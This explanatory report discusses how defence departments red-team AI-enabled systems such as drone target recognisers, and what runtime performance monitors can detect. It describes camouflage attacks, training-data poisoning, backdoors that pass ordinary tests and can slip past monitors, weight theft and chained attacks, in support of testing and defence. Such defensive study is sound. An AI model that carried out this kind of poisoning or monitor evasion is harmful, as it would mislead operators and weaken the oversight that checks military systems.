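# Red-teaming AI-enabled systems in a defence department, and what operational performance monitors can and cannot detect

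## Why defence departments pair red teams with monitors

An AI-enabled system is a vehicle, weapon, sensor or software service in which a trained model performs at least one function. Armed forces use or plan to use such systems to find objects in drone video, plan routes, forecast weather, watch computer networks for intruders and fly uncrewed aircraft. A defence department that fields these systems has to find out how an adversary could make them fail, so it employs a red team, a group that attacks its own side's system as an adversary would. The people who build, operate or defend the system are the blue team. The department also has to notice when a system is failing in use. For this it relies partly on an operational performance monitor, which is software or a procedure that checks the model while it runs and raises an alarm when the model departs from set limits.

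Much of the public reasoning about how red teams and monitors work together comes from the United States, in particular from the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force. Since 2025, the Department of Defense has also called itself the Department of War, and a presidential order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department's Chief Digital and AI Office has become the Super Intelligence Office as a result. The new term does not change existing regulations or mark a technical milestone.

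### A target recogniser and its tests

In a target recogniser, a camera on a drone sends video to a trained model, which marks each object it finds and labels it, for example as a "truck" or "missile launcher". Other software turns the marks into positions on a map, and an operator or a weapon acts on those positions. The AI component is the model and the software that runs it; the camera, radio link, map software and weapon are the surrounding system. The National Academies committee used a similar example, an object detector inside a larger "fix and target" system, to make the point that an adversary can attack the model or anything it depends on. The way engineers join the component to the system can make such attacks easier or harder.

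The surrounding system also determines what counts as failure. Precision is the share of reported targets that are real, and recall is the share of real targets that the model reports. Engineers can usually raise one by letting the other fall. A targeting system may need high precision even if it misses some vehicles, while a surveillance system may need high recall even if it reports some false targets. The same model with the same settings could therefore be acceptable in one system and unacceptable in the other, so engineers need to know the mission before they can set sensible limits for a monitor.

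Air forces have long tested machines before fielding them. Developmental testing checks a system against its technical specification. Operational testing checks whether representative users can carry out the system's mission with it, in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. In the American tradition, as the National Academies committee described it, aircraft went through these as separate phases. A design that failed developmental testing went back to the engineers, one that failed operational testing went back to developmental testing, and one that passed both went to the squadrons. Testing ended some years later, when the service declared full operational capability.

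Testers of an AI component also need ground truth, the correct answers against which they score a model's output. For a target recogniser, this means images in which people have already labelled every vehicle. Ground truth is often missing in the field because the recogniser's job is to identify vehicles that nobody has labelled yet.

Testing can catch unexpected faults where ground truth exists. Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to apply computer vision to drone video, withheld test images from its commercial suppliers. The National Academies committee described an episode from 2019 to 2020 in which an update to a fielded model scored worse than the version it was meant to replace. Every earlier update had brought an improvement, so the team suspected its own test, but more test data gave the same result. The team held the update back even though operators wanted it immediately.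 The supplier had lost several key data scientists, and their replacements had delivered a poorly tested algorithm. No adversary was involved, and the test caught the fault before anyone had guessed the cause.

### Why a model that passes can still fail

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It cites outputs that are unpredictable in practice and can change with small changes in input. Some models are also complex and opaque, with very many parameters and behaviour that depends in complicated ways on the training data, and developers change the configuration quickly. Testers therefore struggle to generalise from the cases they tried to the cases they did not. An engineer who has tested a wing at two loads can infer something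 about how it behaves at the loads in between, but a model that labels two photographs correctly may still mislabel a third that looks, to a person, like a blend of the two.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. In the National Academies committee's example, a recogniser trained without images from below-freezing weather will not be accurate in that weather. Shift can also develop gradually as landscapes change or dirt builds up on a lens, and an update to the camera's software can cause it. The model keeps producing labels and gives no reliable sign that its inputs no longer match its training data.

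More data helps only up to a point, because real conditions are too varied for any one dataset, rare events are hard to capture, and events that have not happened yet can only be simulated. The committee called it "a certainty" that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data. It also noted that most of these models are deterministic, giving the same output for the same input, although AI is commonly thought to be inherently random. Their inputs vary because of noise, faulty equipment and weather, and theory does not yet explain well how models behave when the input is corrupted.

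An adversary can raise a model's error rate by choosing its inputs. A test score is an average over the test images, so it predicts performance in the field only if the mix of images there is similar. Suppose a test set holds 100 vehicles, five of them under camouflage nets, and the recogniser misses three of those five and one of the other 95. Its error rate is 4 per cent, which might well be low enough to pass. If an opponent learns about the nets and puts one on every vehicle, the error rate rises to 60 per cent, although the model hasn't changed. Weather would rarely match a model's weakness so closely, but an enemy has every reason to look for it. The Department of Defense guidebook defines robustness as the ability to avoid unacceptably poor performance whatever the inputs or mission, and notes that models not explicitly trained for robustness tend to do badly by that standard.

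So testing must continue after a system is fielded. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, the Pentagon's first AI chief rejects the idea of testing as "one and done" and wonders whether combat units should have their own qualified AI testers, since a central facility may be too slow in wartime.

### The National Academies' argument

The National Academies, private non-profit institutions that advise the US government, announced their report on 7 September 2023 in a news release, *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (Blatt, 2023). The Department of Defense sponsored the study and asked the committee to compare the Air Force's test methods with those of industry, consider how AI might be corrupted in operations and by cyberattack, and recommend research.

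The National Academies committee had little fielded AI to examine. It cited a count of 80 AI projects across the Air Force and Space Force as of April 2021, 74 of them on research budgets, and knew of no major acquisition programme that had taken modern AI past the prototype stage. Fielding has since accelerated. Users of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that fuses intelligence and speeds up targeting, rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The department's generative-AI service, GenAI.mil, has recorded almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

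The committee found no standard definition of AI corruption, so it defined it as any manipulation, "deliberate or unintentional", of a system's data, hardware or software that causes missing, inaccurate or misleading output, denies people some or all use of the system, or reveals hidden information about how its makers trained or configured it. The definition is intentionally broad, covering both fog in front of a sensor and an intruder on the server. This breadth suits monitors, which may detect a problem long before anyone knows whether an enemy caused it, while red teams work on deliberate corruption.

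The committee adopted computer security's division of attacks into those on availability, integrity and confidentiality. An attack on availability stops the target recogniser's labels from arriving, perhaps by destroying the camera or flooding the network. An attack on integrity makes the labels wrong by tampering with the model, its software, its training data or the scene in front of the camera. An attack on confidentiality, which the committee paired with privacy, exposes information about the model or its training data. For example, an adversary who can submit many inputs to the recogniser and see its answers may work out what data it was trained on. The labels may all be correct during such an attack, in which case a performance monitor would not detect it.

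The committee first argued for ordinary cyber defence, because attackers are most likely to reach an AI component through the networks and software around it. It thought these conventional threats frequently outweigh the new, AI-specific ones, and therefore recommended that the Air Force extend "zero trust" to all its AI-enabled systems. Under zero trust, every user, device and program must continually prove its identity and permissions, instead of gaining general access once inside the network. Denying access protects the training data, and limiting queries makes it harder to extract secrets from the model.

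The committee's findings were mixed on how much a red team still has to do once the networks are secure. It found that published research on attacks assumes free access to the model, and judged such attacks unlikely to be practical against a protected Air Force system. But it also noted that an attack developed on a model the adversary has may work on one it has never seen, and that camouflage and deception require no access at all. These latter risks seem more important for a target recogniser, because securing the network does not stop the enemy from changing how its own vehicles look. Testers also cannot try every possible breach, so some will get through.

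Testing a model on withheld data can show, as happened at Maven, that it has fallen below its required performance, whether the cause is tampering, bad weather or something else. Developmental tests do this in the laboratory, and operational tests expose environmental effects that were absent there. But an adversary with access to the test data can keep out the scenarios that would expose the problem. Some attacks, known as backdoors, also have no effect until a particular input triggers them. Testers cannot try every possible trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass every ordinary test.

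The red team works out which attacks a capable opponent would try, and testers then add those attacks to the tests. In Recommendation 4-4, the National Academies committee advised the Air Force to set up an activity for red-teaming AI-based systems, "implement testing against threats the red-teaming uncovers", and direct its investments to address the findings and add to private research. The committee wanted these teams to be independent but part of the testing enterprise, and to presume attack at every stage of a system's life. It singled out two situations for study. In one, the adversary never breaches the network and relies on camouflage, concealment and denial. In the other, the adversary tries to break in first and then uses whatever attacks its access allows.

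Without follow-up testing, a red-team finding only records what happened in one session. Once testers have turned it into a repeatable case, they can run it against every later version of the model. Developers can also train the model on examples of the attack. The committee cautioned that such defences work against known attacks but not new ones, and that greater robustness often seems to reduce ordinary performance. It also considered the benchmark datasets in most research inadequate for simulating attacks in operations.

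The red team's list will always be incomplete, and so will the tests drawn from it. The committee would use monitors to deal with failures that appear only in use. It described a watchdog outside the model that compares the output with preset limits and takes control if the model exceeds them. Instruments on the fielded system would also warn users of an unexpected drop in performance, which might be the first sign of an attack. The monitor needs testing too. The committee proposed that testers use a simulated backdoor attack to make the model fail and check that the monitor detects the deviation, so the red team's methods would test the monitor as well as the model.

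The committee called monitoring promising but said its feasibility was still being researched. As one reason for caution, it cited a comparison in which OpenAI's GPT-4 became worse at judging its own certainty after the company added "guardrails". This is weak evidence for caution about monitoring, because the comparison was of the model before and after further training, and a monitor that only reads the output doesn't change the model.

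A more serious limit is that monitors may miss narrowly targeted attacks. The committee recommended monitors for attacks that aim to degrade overall performance. A backdoor that makes the recogniser overlook one type of launcher, and only when the launcher carries a certain marking, may barely change any average that a monitor tracks. The committee's remaining advice for such attacks was to make them hard to carry out by keeping adversaries away from the training data.

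## What the red team may test, and who directs it

Before an exercise starts, the red team and the organisation that owns the system agree on what the team may attack. Cyber red teams, which break into their own side's computer networks, record this agreement as rules of engagement. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a Carnegie Mellon University paper with Department of Defense funding, explains that the rules set the scope, the adversary the team will imitate, the legal protection for its members and the red lines that prevent accidental damage. The owner decides the goals, and the team contributes its experience and stays within the limits.

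For an AI-enabled system, the owner must decide whether the red team attacks the AI component alone or the whole system, at what point in the system's life it attacks, how much access the imagined attacker has, and which effects count as success. The same target recogniser may do well under one set of choices and badly under another, so a red-team result is hard to interpret without knowing which choices were made.

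### Component or system, early or late

A red team that receives only the recogniser's model and software can look for images that fool it and for flaws that came in from outside. In *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of its study for the Air Force, a National Academies committee identified the supply chain as the main source of risk to a standalone component. Developers adapt open-source software, and an adversary may have contributed code to it or may know of an undisclosed vulnerability in it. The committee therefore wanted a well-resourced red team and automated code analysis during developmental testing, because complex open-source AI is hard to test thoroughly.

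Once engineers connect the recogniser to a camera, a radio link and map software, the team has much more to attack. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a briefing on a red-teaming programme at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, marked eight points where an attacker could interfere with a battlefield system:

- the environment from which the training data comes
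- the sensors
- the feed from the sensors to the data store
- the database
- the model itself
- the data feed into the running model
- the model's answers, which an attacker can probe for information about the model or its training data
- the scene in front of the sensor during operations, where an attacker can place a trigger or a misleading patch

A team confined to the model file could test perhaps three of these. It might also report attacks that would never work in the field, since an altered image that fools the model on a workstation may not fool it when a moving camera films the image through haze. Bastian complained that most earlier academic work ignored both physically realisable attacks and the full system.

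A red team that finishes its work before a model is fielded does not test how later retraining changes the model. Engineers retrain fielded models on data from operations, and some of that data shows things the enemy arranged. Frequent retraining keeps the model up to date but also lets an adversary gradually push it in a direction that helps the adversary, which the National Academies committee called an inherent trade-off. Separating the training data from operational networks reduces this risk but slows the updates.

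### Which effects count

DARPA's programme sets its limits with a grid of attack vector (the method the attacker uses) against effect. Each can be either AI or "cyber/EW". EW is electronic warfare, such as jamming a radio link or feeding a receiver false signals. The table fills in Bastian's grid with examples for the target recogniser.

| Attack vector | Effect on the AI | Effect on networks, computers or radio |
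|---|---|---|
| AI | In scope: a painted pattern makes the recogniser miss a launcher | Out of scope: an attacker uses a language model to write malware that shuts down the map server |
| Cyber or electronic warfare | In scope: an intruder alters training images so that the recogniser learns the wrong labels | Out of scope: a jammer cuts the drone's radio link |

Only the intended effect of an attack determines whether it is in scope, so an AI red team may use hacking or jamming if the purpose is to make the model go wrong. Bastian considered these combinations of methods the new class of attack that such teams must study. Attacks whose effect falls on the networks, computers or radio links go to ordinary cyber red teams and electronic-warfare testers, who look for stolen passwords, unprotected servers and links that fail under jamming. Bastian listed six established phases of cyber testing,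 from understanding the security requirements to a full adversarial assessment, but found no equivalent phases for AI. In March, Jamison (2026) reported in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* that the department had also issued a new manual on cyber developmental testing.

The boundary is less clear in practice than on the grid. A jammer that garbles the video until the recogniser mislabels trucks affects the AI, but one that cuts the video altogether arguably affects only the link. To the operator, both are failures of the recogniser. The National Academies committee counted both as AI corruption, because its definition included denying people the use of the system.

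DARPA's narrower scope makes sense for a research programme meant to study what is new. It would be risky for a whole department to copy, because an enemy who can switch the recogniser off doesn't need to fool it. The department would need both kinds of red team to test the same system, and someone to compare their findings.

### Attackers outside and inside the network

Assumptions about an attacker's access range from white-box, where the attacker knows the model's internals, to black-box, where the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Some enemies have even less access and know only that a drone is overhead, though they can guess that software is examining the video.

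The National Academies committee asked for red-team research on two adversaries, one who never breaches the network and one who tries to. It expected that even the first could use camouflage, concealment and denial to influence the model's training as well as its use. For example, an army might cover its launchers with one pattern of netting whenever drones pass over in peacetime, then change the pattern when war begins. A model trained on the peacetime images will have learned the wrong appearance, even though the images were genuine and correctly labelled. A red team can test for this without hacking anything, but it needs to know where the training images come from and how often engineers add new ones.

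An intruder can tamper with the data or the model, but may also benefit from just reading them. The committee warned that an adversary who sees the training and test data, without changing them, can use them to find manipulations that work on the fielded system, even though the component functions properly in developmental and operational tests. An intruder who copies the model can practise attacks on the copy for months. The owner can have the red team actually break in, or can give the team the model at the start to test what happens after a breach.

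A drone that the enemy captures intact fits neither description well, since they may have the model without having accessed the network. The committee briefly suggested "battle reserve" models, presumably versions the Air Force would keep out of everyday use so that nobody could study them in advance. These would offer some protection against both capture and theft.

### Does a protected network make the attacks impractical?

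In Finding 5-1, the committee judges that attacks needing free access to the model are unlikely to be practical against protected Air Force systems. If so, a red team should concentrate on break-ins and camouflage, and spend little time on the mathematically optimised attacks that fill the research literature.

Later in the same chapter, the committee repeated the finding but gave reasons to doubt it. Attackers don't need free access to manipulate the environment or to carry out inversion, which recovers information about the training data. Attacks that do need free access may transfer from a model the attacker already has.

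This reply considerably weakens the finding, because network security protects only the deployed model, and an enemy can prepare a transferred attack using a similar one. How similar a model the enemy can obtain depends on what the supplier built the recogniser from. If the supplier adapted a public model using public images, the enemy can download both. Sinha and colleagues point out that developers of open-source models must defend against people with full white-box access, and cannot mitigate vulnerabilities once they have released the model. If the supplier trained the recogniser from scratch on classified imagery, the enemy's substitute will probably be poor, and the finding is much more convincing.

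The finding also depends on how good the protections are. The committee noted that in 2023 the department was applying zero trust only to enterprise systems, not yet to the AI-enabled systems the committee wanted covered. It is hard to rely heavily on these protections when the committee was also recommending that the Air Force strengthen them.

Bastian wrote in March 2025 that nobody had demonstrated adversarial AI attacks in operational settings, but also that operational AI red-teaming did not exist. The lack of demonstrated attacks supports the finding only weakly, because few people may have tried them under realistic conditions.

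So Finding 5-1 gives a reason to look at break-ins and camouflage first, but not to leave the other attacks out. A red team could also test the finding directly by developing an attack on a public model, trying it on the protected recogniser without looking inside, and then repeating the exercise with full access. If the two results are close, keeping the model secret provides little protection against that attack. If full access makes the attack far more effective, secrecy is worth maintaining, and the owner knows how much a leak would help an attacker.

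### Independent, but part of the test enterprise

The National Academies' chapter on how Air Force testing should change, *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), calls for AI red teams to be "integral to AI T&E [test and evaluation], although independent".

The Maven episode shows why independence matters. Operators pressed for an update that had scored worse than the old model, and a red team that answers to the manager who has to deliver the system will feel the same pressure. But a team completely outside the test enterprise may lack the data and technical documents it needs, and may arrive when the design is already fixed. Nobody is then obliged to turn its findings into tests. The committee regarded red teams as a critical part of designing tests and setting requirements, so they have to be involved early and stay through every later stage.

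The committee had two precedents in mind. Pilots known as "red air" have played the enemy in Air Force training for about 40 years, and cyber red teams have done the same on networks for over a decade. Both train the defenders as well as test them. The committee also expected AI red teams to help develop attacks on other countries' AI, and it wanted the work classified accordingly.

The AI red teams would answer to an AI testing "champion", a general or senior civilian with authority delegated by the Secretary of the Air Force. In Finding 4-1 the committee concluded that nobody below the Secretary and the service chiefs had the authority to make the necessary department-wide changes. The committee welcomed the Air Force's 2022 decision to make the commander of its 96th Operations Group chief of AI test and operations, but that post also lacked the authority. The committee did not want the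 Air Force's chief data and AI officer to double as champion, because the job needs particular expertise in testing. Separating the two jobs also keeps the office that promotes AI from directing the red teams.

Finding people for a red team is harder. Several speakers told the committee that the Air Force had no baseline count of its staff with AI skills or experience of testing AI, and the committee judged that the Air Force could not build the workforce it needed within five years. DARPA's approach is to combine military operators, government bodies, companies and federally funded or university-affiliated research centres in one red team. No single organisation then has to supply all the experts, but this doesn't settle who decides whether a team is competent. According to Bastian, no organisation in the department had proper guidelines to certify, accredit and employ AI red teams.

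### What kind of work AI red-teaming is

One way to fill that gap is to use cyber red teams' existing institutions. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming is a specialised development of cyber red-teaming and that the two communities should merge. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. Every AI paper recorded an attack on an AI component, but none reported the stages that come before an attack in cyber work, such as agreeing terms and scanning for weaknesses. None of the cyber papers recorded a team exploiting an AI component.

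Their main argument is that attackers take the easiest route, whether it runs through a model or a server. Components that are safe alone can be vulnerable in combination, and engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts if they add the right controls. A team that looks at only one kind of component will misjudge both cases. They argue that merging would also give AI red teams ready-made rules of engagement, procedures for disclosing vulnerabilities and well-maintained tools. They expect cyber red-teaming to absorb AI because it has already absorbed the internet, cloud computing and connected household devices.

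They concede that AI will change cyber practice. A programmer can often fix an ordinary software flaw with a few lines of code. But researchers have studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, for over a decade and have made little progress in making models resist them. A red team therefore has to report some weaknesses as permanent and advise the owner to build other protections around the model. For a target recogniser, that might mean requiring a second sensor to confirm a launcher before anyone fires at it.

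Opponents of a merger think that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues answer that the vulnerabilities are the same even if the systems differ. That claim goes too far, since they also describe flaws that nobody can patch, but their point about attackers doesn't depend on it. The literature count is weaker support because military red teams rarely publish, so their absence from 69 papers is poor evidence that they have never attacked a model.

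*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that cybersecurity, and then AI companies, narrowed red-teaming from an exercise in critical thinking to a search for ways to break things. The "red" comes from Kriegsspiel, a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces were Prussian and red pieces were the enemy. After the attacks of September 2001, the US military set up red teams to challenge its own planners' assumptions. In that tradition, a red team questions a plan before anyone carries it out, so testing a finished product comes too late.

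One proposal is for red teams to work at two levels. Micro-level red-teaming examines the model. Macro-level red-teaming follows the whole system through seven stages, from inception to retirement, and includes lawyers, policy staff and experts in the field where people will use the system. At inception, the team asks whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do. At the design stage, it checks that engineers are including ways to observe and control the system, since adding a monitor later is much harder.

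Sinha and colleagues and Majumdar and colleagues both criticise AI red teams for concentrating on the model, and both think these teams should learn from cybersecurity. They disagree about whether a red team needs an adversary. Sinha and colleagues treat imitating an adversary as the defining feature of red teaming. Majumdar and colleagues ask what the organisation did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real conditions, and the answer may not involve an enemy.

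A defence department has practical reasons to keep its red team acting as an adversary. If testers find that a net hides a launcher from the recogniser, they can turn that finding into a repeatable test. They can't do the same with the finding that commanders will trust the recogniser too much, although it may matter more. The authority required also differs. A technical team needs permission to attack a system, while a team that asks whether the system should exist must be able to contradict the senior people who ordered it. It seems sensible to do both separately, with the broader review taking place before the department commits to the system and not replacing the attacks that follow.

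### Rules on paper

In the United States, instructions and manuals set out what test organisations must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to a briefing from CSIAC (2025), a Department of Defense information centre. The department's February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems gives government test teams non-binding, consensus-based guidance and leaves a fuller treatment of generative AI for later releases. In September 2025 the department added a companion guidebook on autonomous systems, which draws on its binding policies (Department of Defense, 2025).

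Operational testing has a firmer basis. The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire testing examines how well weapons destroy their targets and how well vehicles survive being hit. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees such testing across the armed services, issued the manual.

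The main directive for weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which covers autonomy in weapon systems. It requires rigorous verification of hardware and software, and realistic developmental and operational testing. The National Academies committee highlighted a passage that has the operational test director evaluate weapons under his oversight in "realistic operational conditions, including potential adversary action". This gives red-teaming some basis in binding policy, though the passage does not mention AI red teams. The directive does not cover systems that aren't weapons, so it would not apply to a recogniser that only helps analysts search video.

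Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon at both stages. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, when an untested weakness might do the most harm.

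These rules may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. A Senate panel has approved a proposal that would put the review process into law and specify testing criteria, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

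### Fewer people to apply them

The office responsible for the operational-test manual has lost most of its staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30 and ordered contractor support to end within seven days, according to Defense News's *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. The office had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list in 2025. That is about 1.4 programmes per authorised civilian position before the cut and nearly six after it, although not everyone in the office oversees programmes.

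The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. But staff told the auditors that they now had more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, and that the loss of expertise made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also worried that the services could avoid some tests by using a faster acquisition route called the middle tier. In February 2026 the office's list included only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts, according to Defense News.

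Responsibility for AI policy has also moved. The Chief Digital and AI Office, since renamed, leads on AI across the department, while the services and agencies carry out the work. The office reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department moved it to the under secretary for research and engineering, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). That under secretary's office also produced the developmental-test guidebook, and he approves autonomous weapons before development. One official therefore oversees much of both the push to adopt AI and the guidance on testing it. This makes the operational test office's independence more valuable at a time when that office has less capacity.

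Within the AI office, a Responsible AI Division is responsible for building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the division had filled three of its 10 authorised positions by February 2026. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by then. GAO also surveyed 10 parts of the department about one use of AI each. *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that seven respondents expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether there would be any. If the people responsible for a system don't know whether anyone will monitor it, a red team can hardly test the monitoring. The survey dates from the summer of 2025, and its 10 cases can't represent the whole department.

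Congress may require suppliers to give the department more information. In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would make companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more disclose their security practices and who has access to their model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The companies would have to report national security incidents, such as theft of the weights, within 72 hours of discovery. They would have to report vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days of determining that the problem is material.

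The reporting duties could improve the assumptions behind a red-team test, though they would not be a test themselves. Finding 5-1 depends on the enemy not having the model, and at present a supplier may be the only party that knows whether this is still true. If a supplier reported stolen weights, the red team would know to repeat its tests with white-box access.

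## How a red-team exercise runs and is scored

After the owner and the red team agree what the team may attack, testers have to plan the exercise, run it, and record the outcome in a form they can compare with later tests. For years American cyber testers did this in six phases, and Bastian wanted an AI version of that sequence. By his account, AI security had only rough counterparts to the first three phases, in which people discussed requirements and possible attacks in the abstract and looked for vulnerabilities in isolation. It had no counterpart to the last three, in which a team attacks the system under increasingly realistic conditions.

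Bastian took the phases from the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation Guidebook 2.0, Change 1* (2020). Phases 1 to 4 belong to developmental testing, and phases 5 and 6 to operational testing. Applying the phases to the target recogniser shows where an AI component makes the work harder.

### Phases 1 and 2: what to protect, and from where

In phase 1, testers try to understand the security requirements. They start with the system's design documents and a threat assessment from intelligence specialists, and produce a first test plan and a set of measurable requirements. They need to be involved this early because contractors build and test only to the written requirements.

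*Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025), a Pentagon briefing on cyber testing, shows how to write such requirements, using an invented dispatch system for emergency vehicles. The general requirement is that the system keeps doing its job after an intruder has compromised part of it. Standard breaks this into parts that a tester can time. Once the equipment in a vehicle detects a compromise, it must switch to a limited mode within 60 seconds, and in that mode it must still report the vehicle's location with a delay of no more than 10 seconds. Standard assigns each part to a particular component, so that testers can tell which component has failed.

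An equivalent requirement for the recogniser might set a minimum recall for launchers under camouflage nets. This is harder to write than a time limit because it must specify the type of net, the light and the height of the drone, all of which affect recall. A requirement that the recogniser "resist adversarial attack" would be too vague for the red team to measure.

Phase 2 characterises the attack surface, meaning all the places where an attacker could reach the system. Testers use the design and the threat assessment to list possible ways in and plan how to measure what each would do to the mission. According to a briefing at NDIA, a defence industry association, phases 1 and 2 together determine the scope of the test, the tools and facilities it needs, and the skills the opposing force must have.

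Standard's example rates each entry point from 1 to 5 on two measures, the feasibility of an attack and the capability of the adversary. Deliveries from the equipment's suppliers score 5 on both. The terminals' USB ports score 4 for capability, because the adversary is good at exploiting such ports, but only 1 for feasibility, because these ports are disabled and filled with epoxy. An AI red team could rate the recogniser's weak points in the same way, but it would have much less evidence to go on, since hardly anyone has tried these attacks outside a laboratory.

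### The pipeline and its eight points of entry

The attack surface of an AI-enabled system includes the equipment that produces the model as well as the equipment that runs it. Bastian drew both as a single pipeline. For example, when the drone's sensors record a launcher, they send the picture to a data pipeline, where software receives, stores and sorts it. Developers train a model on the sorted data, evaluate it, package it and place it in a store of finished models. A program called the orchestrator then sends the model to the drone, where it examines new pictures, some of which may later become training data.

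Five of the eight points that Bastian marked for attack lie on the way to the finished model, and the other three affect it in service. The first point is the scene that training images come from, and the last is the scene in front of the camera during operations. These may be the same stretch of road at different times, but attacks on the first take longer to test. During operations, a red team can put a misleading patch beside the road, see whether it works and try another the same afternoon. To test whether a staged scene corrupts the model, it has to wait for developers to collect the images, sort them and retrain. Bastian's programme therefore includes a working retraining pipeline in its exercises. In reply to a prospective bidder's question, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) said there was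 no guarantee that the blue team would train on the red team's poisoned data, though the exercises would test poisoned pipelines. That seems right, because in real life the people sorting the data might discard the poisoned images.

An attacker can also use several points of attack in sequence, which DARPA calls an AI kill chain. In one example from Bastian's solicitation for the programme, an intruder copies the model's weights to make a later attack more effective. In another, an intruder gets into the store of retraining data and makes the model worse in one environment while it still performs well on test ranges. Rating each point separately, as in Standard's example, could miss such combinations. Copying the weights might be given a low priority because it does no immediate damage, even though it could be the step that allows an adversarial patch to work.

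### Phases 3 and 4: attacks while engineers can still change the design

Phase 3 is cooperative vulnerability identification. Testers work with the developers to look for weaknesses in an early version of the system, using the list of possible attacks. They produce a list of vulnerabilities and suggested remedies. After each repair they run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that the repair works and has broken nothing else. For the recogniser, it would make sense for the developers to hand over the model's weights and the history of its training data, because the aim is to find as many weaknesses as possible, including those an outsider could not find.

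This loop of finding, fixing and verifying works less well for a trained model because, as Sinha and colleagues pointed out, some of its weaknesses have no known fix. Even when retraining helps, it can change the model's answers to any image, so a regression test has to cover the full range of scenes, not just those the repair targeted.

In phase 4, contractor and government testers form a joint team and attack the system's critical functions as an adversary would. They use the attack plans from phase 2 against the system as repaired in phase 3. The aim is now to find out whether an attacker can use the system's flaws to disrupt the mission, rather than to count them. An attacker might, for instance, keep a launcher off the operator's map for ten minutes. Engineers use the results to make more repairs, and the team attacks again.

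### Phases 5 and 6: attacks on a unit in the field

An operational test agency takes over in phase 5, the cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment. The agency combines data from all earlier tests with data from cooperative tests of the system in its operational setting. It learns how secure the system is where troops will use it and gathers reconnaissance for the final attack. This head start is reasonable because a red team may have a week, while a real enemy could have spent months studying the system.

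In Phase 6, the adversarial assessment, the red team attacks a unit that has trained with the system and is using it. The testers record the effects on the unit's critical missions and how well its defences work. According to guidance from the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E (2018), maintainers, network defenders, administrators and help desk staff may also need to take part, along with other systems that exchange information with the one under test. Including them could change the result considerably. For example, an operator who sees a launcher that the recogniser has missed may report it anyway or may believe the empty map, but a test of the model alone would count the same miss in both cases.

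Under the Department of Defense's 2020 guidebook, testers return to phases 1 and 2 after a significant change in the system's architecture, the threat or the operating environment. Retraining a model arguably counts as such a change, since it can create new weaknesses. If engineers retrain every month, the red team won't be able to repeat every phase each time. It would have to keep a library of its attacks, rerun them automatically after each retraining, and do the full assessment only after larger changes.

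### The department has dropped the six phases

When Bastian presented the phases in March 2025 as a model for AI, the department was already replacing them. The Defense Acquisition University (DAU) had advertised a webinar on new guidance that would retire the phases and terms such as "cooperative vulnerability identification". The guidance was due in spring 2024 but came out in June 2025. The following month, Standard told an audience, "No more six phases". Testers now repeat a cycle of planning, preparing, executing, evaluating and reporting for as long as the system is in use.

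Most of the work itself remains. A Department of Defense (2023) briefing included all six phases in its chart of the coming approach, and Standard's list of tests still includes attack-surface analysis, penetration testing and the simulation of realistic attacks. The list also includes "purple team" testing, in which attackers and defenders work together to improve the defences. Standard expected an online appendix on AI-enabled systems in August 2025.

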